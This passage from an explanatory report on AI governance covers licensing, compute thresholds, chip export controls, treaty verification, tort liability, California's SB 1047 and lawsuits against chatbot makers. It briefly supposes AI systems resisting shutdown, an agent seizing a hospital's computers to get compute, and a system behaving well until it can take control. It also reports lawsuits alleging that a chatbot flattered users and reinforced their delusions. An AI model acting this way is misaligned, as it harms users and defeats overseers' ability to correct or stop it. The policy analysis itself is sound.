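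A deployment licence may come too late, because a model can do harm before its release if thieves steal it or the developer's own staff use it. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on public websites. Drug regulation is a poor guide here, because a model might copy itself to thousands of computers, which an unapproved drug in a laboratory cannot do. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to better precedents. American law requires special certification to test experimental aircraft, and laboratories holding certain dangerous pathogens must register, have their staff screened and accept inspections.

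A development licence covers this early danger, but the regulator has to judge a model that doesn't exist yet. It can inspect the developer's security and training plans, although most evidence about capabilities comes later. The 2024 bill would therefore have required permits at several stages. The Center's summary of the 2025 bill mentions permits only for deployment, along with security standards for data centres, so the later bill seems to sacrifice some early control for a simpler process.

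Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 bill an unconstitutional "prior restraint", the legal term for requiring permission before someone speaks. American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech, so the objection can't be dismissed. It is strongest for open-weight models, because developers would need a licence to publish them. Those models would also have the most trouble meeting the bill's requirements. By thezvi's count they would fail five of eight criteria for deployment, because once anyone can download a model, the developer can't trace its use, prevent changes to it or shut it down.

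In 2026 the American government came close to licensing without passing a licensing law. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, describes the June directive against Anthropic as a "de facto licensing regime", though formally it only stopped foreign nationals from using the company's Fable 5 model. In early August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most advanced models and chose not to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. Under the 2024 bill, a developer would at least have known the criteria, the deadline and where to appeal. People who oppose licensing because it gives officials too much discretion have reason to prefer a statute like that to the June directive.

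### Why computing power is a useful handle

Before anyone trains a model, a licensing law has to identify who must apply for a licence. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines the systems it covers by their capabilities. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists some of them, including the ability to speed up AI research and to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down. These capabilities are close to what people fear, but testers can measure them only once a system exists. By contrast, a developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use before it starts.

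*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data or algorithms. Large training runs are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Compute is also easy to count. Finally, only a few companies can carry out some of the steps in making advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on them.

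A training run of 10^26 operations, the level in SB 53, would occupy 20,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips for nearly five months. This rough estimate assumes that each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second at most and that training typically achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw nearly 30 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 American homes. A company could hide such a site from its neighbours, but would struggle to hide it from the electricity supplier, the chip maker and the tax authorities at once.

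### How a training threshold works

Engineers estimate the compute for training a language model with a simple formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). For each token, making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so the total is roughly six operations per parameter per token.

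A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

This is just below 10^26. With 5 percent more data, the run would cross the threshold, although the two models would be almost equally capable. Any numerical threshold, such as a speed limit, creates such cases. They matter little if the developer's next model is much larger.

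Choosing what to count is harder. The 2024 model bill measured the "final training run", so a developer might try to move some of the work into earlier or later stages. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these N should include only the active parameters. The formula leaves out the compute that a model uses to reason after training, which can improve its answers considerably. It can also understate the compute behind a model trained on another model's output. In March 2023 Stanford researchers spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT. This was much cheaper than training from scratch, but in later tests their model, Alpaca, performed worse than ChatGPT.

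### How better algorithms erode it

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls to a tenth in about 2.1 years (3^2.1 ≈ 10). A capability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would then need about 10^25 early in 2026, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover a new model with that capability.

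Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency vary a good deal. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) compared models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed in January 2025 that the gain had reached about fourfold a year.

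In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested individual improvements on small models. Combined with estimates from other studies, their results accounted for less than a hundredfold gain over the eleven years, compared with the 22,000-fold gain implied by Ho and colleagues. Most of the difference came from improvements that help much more at large scale, especially the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models.

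| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | Below about 1.5 times | More than 5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.7 years |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |

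Under every estimate in the table, a legislature's threshold would last less than ten years. But the small-model result is mildly reassuring about developers who stay below the threshold. If the largest gains come only with a great deal of compute, a small group far below the frontier will catch up more slowly than the average rate implies. These studies describe past progress, and AI systems that do research themselves could make future gains faster.

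A fixed threshold also becomes too broad, because developers spend more on compute each year and ordinary commercial models eventually cross it. Lowering the threshold to keep up with better algorithms makes this worse. The 2024 bill required the agency to review its thresholds every September, but the agency could only correct inadequate ones. thezvi wanted the review to remove unnecessary thresholds as well.

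Another approach, which Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue for in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, is to regulate large AI developers as a whole, whichever models they build. Such a law would still apply to a company after its algorithms improved, and it could also cover work done before a model is finished. But it could miss a small company that builds something dangerous cheaply. The revenue threshold in SB 53 and the spending threshold in the 2025 model bill both leave that risk in place to avoid burdening smaller developers. This tradeoff seems sensible for now, because a company near the frontier needs enormous sums of money, but it becomes less sensible each year as efficiency improves.

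### Export controls as a test of enforcement

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions are the best evidence of how well a government can control computing power in practice.

Companies quickly found gaps in the first rules, which limited how fast chips could exchange data with each other. Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections and the same computing speed. In October 2023 the Commerce Department replaced this limit with one on performance density (performance relative to chip size) and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

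Chinese developers then turned to renting the most advanced chips in data centres abroad, which appeared to be lawful even though buying them was not. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips, importing far more than their economies would suggest. The shift supports the claim that compute is detectable, since it was plain in the trade figures for years before the government acted.

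Part of the delay was deliberate. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports that the Trump administration had no replacement ready when it announced that May, just before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration also agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

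On 19 November 2026, a House committee chairman released licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues. These included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. If Tencent's chips were all as fast as H200s, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia said it had since halted H200 shipments to China, so the records show what officials were willing to allow but are not evidence that Chinese developers received the chips.

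On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict the renting of AI chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China, or in another restricted country, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. On the assumptions used above, 750 chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, but less than six weeks for one of 10^24.

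Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit. Data centres that share workloads count as one, and the rule covers chips already installed abroad if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes. Suppliers must find out who a data centre's customers are. If the data centre refuses to tell them, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence as well, though American companies are exempt if they report monthly.

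The rule's legal basis is less secure. The department had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and had asked Congress for a new law to cover remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department now claims this authority under the existing statute. The department also says that renting compute to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies doing it. A data centre operator facing a penalty would have plausible grounds to sue.

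The record of individual cases is also mixed. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce said it had followed proper procedure. On 23 November 2026, after a public scandal about Megaspeed's links to Nvidia's chief executive, Commerce put it and six other companies on its trade blacklist.

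In November members of Congress were trying to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill, with support from the House leaders of both parties. Lau and colleagues report that the revised AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Lawmakers were also circulating text from the Chip Security Act, which would require ways to check where exported chips are. A statute would settle much of the doubt about the November rule and make it harder for a later administration to approve sales quietly.

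The controls did make compute harder for Chinese developers to get, since an overseas rental industry would not have developed if they could simply buy the chips. But the controls also show that a concentrated supply chain doesn't enforce anything by itself. It gives officials a few places to apply pressure, but the companies there have strong reasons to lobby against it. A compute limit on American developers would face the same lobbying, but it would be easier to inspect because most of their chips are in countries where the United States or its allies can send inspectors.

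### What an agreement between states would need

Governments that agreed to limit training would each want to know that the others were complying. At a minimum, states would have to declare their large data centres, inspectors would have to be able to check what happened inside them, and somebody would have to be able to account for missing chips.

In November 2025, MIRI, which had stopped prioritising technical research in 2024, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and the parties would track new chips from the factory.

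The 16-chip limit is strict because a small number of chips can break a low training cap. Twenty thousand H100s need nearly five months to perform 10^26 operations, but only 200 are needed to reach 10^24 in the same time. Inspectors enforcing the lower cap would therefore have to notice a few missing racks of equipment, so that cap is much harder to verify, though safer if it works. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24, which leaves inspectors plenty of time to find them.

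Better algorithms can weaken the treaty's cap, just as they can weaken a domestic threshold. If efficiency tripled each year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at signing would fit under the 10^24 cap after about four years. MIRI's draft therefore also bans some AI research. This ban is the draft's hardest provision to enforce, because researchers can share an idea in conversation and test it on very few chips. MIRI says governments don't yet have the political will for such an agreement, and that advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

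Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, examined how to verify limits on AI training in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Training and permitted uses of AI run on the same chips, so counting the chips in a data centre reveals little about what they are being used for. In Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. An inspector would later check that the fingerprints from a sample of chips matched the records, without having to see the weights or the data.

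Random sampling makes this affordable. If a share f of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. Inspectors who checked only 300 chips would have about a 95 percent chance of detecting the run, as long as they chose the chips at random and the saved records were genuine. Ensuring both would take effort, because the country might try to alter the software on its chips and would have a strong incentive to steer inspectors away from the chips it used for the run.

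Sampling also misses undeclared data centres, so Shavit added supply-chain monitoring. Inspectors would compare the number of chips leaving factories with the number that owners had declared or destroyed. This is practical because few factories make advanced chips, but it is less reliable for chips sold before tracking began. Shavit's proposal broke a vague political difficulty into engineering problems that people could work on, but it did not show that anyone had solved them. No government yet requires AI chips to keep the records the proposal depends on.

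A trusted computer can check roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip produces using a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. The check fails if someone extracts the key and answers from another machine. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing, so it would complement inspection rather than replace it.

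Location verification is the closest of these techniques to routine use, because enforcing export controls also requires it. In November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. A treaty could build on the same system, but Chinese officials are unlikely to trust location checks run by an American company under American export law, so both sides would have to be able to examine the equipment.

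### Where the United States and China stand

Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States and China had agreed in September 2026 to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would let each side warn the other quickly about serious AI incidents, and that they expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

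Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions by AI. At the same summit, Trump rejected global regulation that might restrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

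None of these statements commits either country to limit training, list its data centres or allow inspections. Even the incident channel needs institutions that don't fully exist. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. Without a federal reporting duty, an American official could learn of an incident only if a developer chose to disclose it or a narrower law required it.

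The chip dispute makes further progress harder. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, and the trade truce between the United States and China was due to expire on 10 January 2027. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. He still saw value in talks that help each government understand the risks. A working incident channel would also give officials practice in exchanging sensitive technical information, which any later inspection system would require on a much larger scale.

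## 2024 to 2026: liability, insurance and California's failed bill SB 1047

Tort law lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury, so courts can make an AI developer pay for harm without waiting for a treaty or a licensing agency. The prospect of paying large damages may persuade a company to be careful, depending on what the injured person has to prove and how much the company can pay.

### Negligence and strict liability

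Most American injury claims rest on negligence. The claimant has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Judges and economists often describe reasonable care as a comparison between the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents. If a $1 million test would remove a 1 percent chance of a $500 million accident, it prevents $5 million of expected harm, so a developer that skips it is negligent. If the test costs $10 million, the developer may skip it, and the victims bear any loss.

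Gabriel Weil, a law professor, explains in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* why negligence law is poorly suited to frontier AI. A claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and often nobody knows what would have made the model safe. Courts also don't count not building the model as a reasonable precaution. A developer that took every normal precaution would therefore not be liable for negligence, even if the project was too dangerous to attempt.

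Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of a neighbour's pet tiger that bites off someone's hand and rubble from a dynamite blast. American courts apply this rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and remain very risky even when everyone takes reasonable care. A developer that has to pay for every accident has a reason to ask whether to build a model at all, as well as how to build it. A court could classify training unpredictable AI systems as abnormally dangerous, or a state legislature could tell its courts to do so. But a judge would first have to accept that the training is dangerous, which the developer would dispute.

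Neither rule deters a harm much larger than the company can pay. Take a developer worth $200 billion whose next model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, which is nearly a year of the world's economic output. The expected harm is

(1/10,000) × $100 trillion = $10 billion

The developer can lose only the $200 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $20 million. It has no financial reason to spend more than that to remove the danger, although the public would benefit from precautions costing up to 500 times as much. If the accident killed everyone or destroyed the legal system, the developer would pay nothing.

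### Charging for near misses

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages. These are sums that a court adds to a victim's compensation, usually to punish a defendant or deter others. Under his proposal, a developer that caused a small accident would also pay for the catastrophe that the same kind of failure could have caused:

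punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm ÷ chance of a smaller accident that can be brought to court

An AI agent might, for example, shut down a hospital's computers while trying to obtain more computing power. The hospital could sue, and the accident would be a sign that the developer can't fully control its agents. If the expected uninsurable harm is $10 billion, as above, and the chance of the smaller accident is 1 in 10, the punitive damages are

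$10 billion ÷ (1/10) = $100 billion

The developer now has a 1 in 10 chance of paying $100 billion, so its expected liability is $10 billion, equal to the expected harm. Suppose it could halve the chance of catastrophe by spending $1 billion on safety. This would reduce its expected liability by about $10 million under ordinary liability rules but by about $5 billion under Weil's rule, so under Weil's rule the developer would spend the money.

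The charge would apply only if the best ways of preventing the small accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. If a chatbot harms someone by giving the wrong dose of a medicine, fixing that fault may do little to keep a more capable system under control. Without this condition, a developer could avoid the charge by eliminating small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil acknowledges this problem and would have the formula give heavy weight to how closely the two risks are connected.

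The proposal includes compulsory insurance because many developers couldn't pay the punitive damages. A company worth $20 billion can't lose more than that, so if it has a 1 in 10 chance of owing $100 billion, it expects to lose only $2 billion. The expected harm is $10 billion. Executives who think the danger is imaginary, or who don't expect any small accidents, would also ignore the threat of damages. If the law required the company to insure the full amount, an insurer would charge at least $10 billion and would have its own reasons to check the model.

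Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would insure a training run based on the capabilities it expected the model to have, and a release based on those found in testing. It could go ahead only if an insurer would sell it a policy it could afford. The requirement would work much like a licence, with an insurer in place of the regulator.

### What courts and insurers would have to know

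The damages depend on probabilities that nobody knows. In the example, they would be $1 billion if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a million, and $1 trillion if it were 1 in 1,000. Experts on AI risk disagree about the chance by at least that much, and a jury would have to choose between their testimony. A legislature could instead set a schedule of charges, which would be crude but would tell developers the amounts in advance. A crude charge could still improve on ordinary damages, which in the example make the developer bear only one five-hundredth of the expected harm.

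Claimants must also prove causation, even under strict liability. Weil expects this to be easier for AI than for climate change, because many injuries will be traceable to one system and the companies behind it. That seems right when an agent breaks into a network and leaves records of what it did, but less convincing when a terrorist asked a chatbot for advice months before an attack and also read textbooks. In either case, the developer holds most of the evidence, so independent audits could help courts as well as insurers.

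Insurers normally set prices from past claims. They have records of millions of car crashes, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe from which they could estimate the risk of another. An insurer might charge far too little in order to win business, or refuse to sell a policy. If the law forbade training without insurance and every insurer refused, the law would amount to a ban on training. Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators carry insurance but capped what they would owe after a major accident. The cap helped a new industry to start, but it also weakened the deterrent against the worst accidents, which is the opposite of what Weil intends.

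Existing law makes the punitive part of the plan difficult. Courts award punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and no precedent lets them award damages for a disaster that never happened. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the hospital had lost $50 million, a $100 billion award would be 2,000 times its loss. Weil thinks courts have the power to change the common-law rules, but that the change is more likely to come through legislation. Legislators could also warn developers in advance, whereas courts have to wait for a case, and powerful AI might arrive before the first cases finish.

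The plan works worst against dangers that give no warning. If an AI system behaved well until it was able to take control, there would be no small accident to sue over. Weil concedes that liability would then deter little, and says it isn't clear that any politically realistic policy would do much better. Licences and compute limits don't depend on an earlier accident, which is an advantage if the first accident could be a catastrophe.

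Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung argued that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulators were ready. Anderljung had led the 2023 licensing proposal. Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability deals directly with the central problem that developers impose risks on other people. Liability also lets companies choose their own precautions, and they know their systems better than officials do. This is an advantage while experts disagree about what makes a model safe, but it disappears if the company expects never to pay damages.

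### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. The final bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, as well as versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

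The main duties followed the stages of a model's life:

- **Before training**, a developer had to secure the model against theft, write a safety plan, publish a version of it and be able to shut the model down.
- **Before release**, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially help with a critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.
- **Afterwards**, it had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

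Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) notes that the shutdown duty applied only to models the company directly controlled, so a developer wouldn't have had to switch off copies that other people had downloaded. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model. The bill also protected employees who reported dangers, and planned a public computing cluster for researchers. thezvi's *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* summarises most of the safeguards as requirements to have a policy, tell the state what it is and follow it.

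Only the attorney general could sue for breaches of the safety duties. If a breach caused death, injury or property damage, or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used in training, and 30 percent for a later breach. A developer that had spent $100 million on compute would face a penalty of up to $10 million for a first breach, ten times the maximum under SB 53. The attorney general could also seek damages and ask a court to stop dangerous conduct.

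SB 1047's liability standard was close to ordinary negligence, because the developer's main duty was to take reasonable care. The bill made that duty more definite, since a court could compare what the company did with its own safety plan. It did not impose strict liability or require insurance. Punitive damages would have been available only under California's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud, so the bill did not provide for Weil's proposed charge for near misses.

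### How the bill lost some of its force

Wiener accepted several changes in August 2024, many of them in response to Anthropic.

| | Before the August changes | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause critical harm | "Reasonable care" to prevent an unreasonable risk |
| Penalties before any harm | Available for unsafe practices | Only for an imminent threat to public safety |
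| False statements about compliance | Possible prosecution for perjury | No special criminal penalty |
| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | A nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency |

The governor and the legislature would have appointed the board, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The most important change was to penalties. The earlier text would have let the state fine a developer for careless safety work before it hurt anyone, but under the final text the state would usually have had to wait until someone was hurt. That change brought back the weakness that all liability has when accidents are very large.

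Anthropic then wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, whose company xAI might have had to comply with it. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies signed a letter supporting it. The bill's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

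OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047. OpenAI argued that rules on national security should come from the federal government. Other opponents feared that a developer who published a model would be liable for what strangers did with it. Several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed the bill, so the dispute didn't follow party lines.

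The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024. The assembly passed the amended version by 48 to 16 in August, and the senate approved the changes by 30 to 9. Opposition had grown over the summer even though the bill had become milder. Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the assembly, six more than the bill received.

### The veto, and what each side made of it

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the senate, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and compute instead of the risk they posed. He argued that small, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law that left them out could give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and that it would impose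 strict standards on even the most basic functions of a large model.

The first objection has some merit, since better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a dangerous capability. But it supports adding rules for smaller models, which would have increased the burden on the industry Newsom wanted to protect. The second objection applies to harms such as unfair hiring software, where the danger depends on the setting, but it applies less well to biological weapons, because someone could ask an ordinary chatbot for help with one.

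Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should act before a major catastrophe, and said the state might have to do so alone if Congress did nothing. He also wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and asked a group of experts to help the state write workable rules. The group included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047.

TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* quotes Wiener calling the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations". He said the companies still faced no binding American restrictions and Congress seemed unable to impose any. The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, were more hopeful. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), they credited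 the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement and promised to keep working on legislation. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, said it would have stifled innovation, but also expected more work on AI standards the following year.

SB 1047's failure gave some support to doubts that political work could succeed. A small group of advocates had found a capable legislator, won over famous scientists and accepted large concessions, and the governor still vetoed the bill. But California is home to most leading American developers, and both houses of its legislature had voted to impose duties on them to reduce catastrophic risk. That is hard to reconcile with the older belief that legislators would not take the subject seriously.

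Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, so his veto of SB 1047 is weaker evidence that such laws were impossible. But to get SB 53, advocates gave up the provisions that would have cost developers most: the duty to be able to shut a model down, the yearly audit and the penalties tied to actual harm.

### Damages suits under existing law

Meanwhile, families have sued developers under laws not written with AI in mind. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the mother of a 14-year-old boy in Florida blamed his suicide on a chatbot. In May 2025, a federal judge let her claims of defective design and failure to warn go ahead, and the case settled before any ruling on their merits.

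Lawyers describe that decision in different ways. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), the court treated the chatbot as a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says the question remained open. The judge had treated the app as a product at an early stage of the case, and only for claims about its design, not the ideas it expressed. The distinction matters because American courts can hold the maker of a defective product strictly liable, while a claim about a service usually requires proof of negligence.

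OpenAI faces most of the later suits. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI replied that his own misuse of the product had caused or contributed to his death, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In February 2026 a California judge ordered the Raine case and eleven others to proceed together in San Francisco. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) reproduces the order and the motion behind it. The motion describes eight cases, five of which concern deaths. Four of those five accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against deliberately encouraging suicide.

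The coordination order settles only how the cases will proceed, and news reports up to early December 2026 mention no verdicts. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". It may also rely on the First Amendment and on Section 230, a federal law that largely protects websites from liability for what their users post. Claimants try to avoid both defences by challenging the chatbot's design, such as its tendency to flatter users, instead of particular sentences it produced.

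Two other disputes are closer to the catastrophes that worry the AI safety community, because in each a user of the chatbot killed other people. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because the state suit existed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. The judge did not decide whether the chatbot had caused either death.

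The other dispute concerns a shooting at Florida State University in 2025 that killed two people. Victims' families and survivors say ChatGPT helped the gunman. In October 2026 OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that it is not liable when a criminal uses factual information (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended their complaints, and OpenAI asked again for dismissal on 25 November (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). A developer whose model had helped someone make a biological weapon would probably raise the same defence, so a ruling on it could matter well beyond these suits.

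### The state attorneys general

State attorneys general can stop a charity from misusing its assets, and they had already used this older power over OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer control the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, examined the plan. After talks with both, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control.

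The two offices let a revised plan go ahead in October 2025, with conditions. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. A safety committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. OpenAI can't drop these terms unilaterally, though it can drop those of the accord it signed at the White House a year later. But most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so the committee is less independent than it sounds. The method also depends on OpenAI's charitable origins, so it wouldn't work on Google or Meta.

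On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The states allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety while designing it to encourage dependence and reinforce delusions. According to the Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*, they also accuse the company of creating a public nuisance. Florida had sued OpenAI in June.

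The suits follow a strategy that worked against social media. Meta had agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Eight attorneys general have sued OpenAI so far, seven of them Republicans, compared with the 42 who took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). OpenAI says it has built strong protections for teenagers and wants state policies that apply to the whole industry.

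Most of the allegations concern harm to individual users, but Arkansas also wants the court to restrict advanced AI testing and the development of self-improving models until OpenAI has more safeguards, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. If a judge agreed, a state consumer law would partly serve as a licensing requirement. The request seems ambitious for a case about misleading advertising, since courts usually try to fit a remedy to the wrong they have found.

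The suits were less than two months old in early December. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa and Kansas in November. The new officials could continue, settle or drop their predecessors' cases. California has not joined, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office was looking closely at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The Federal Trade Commission

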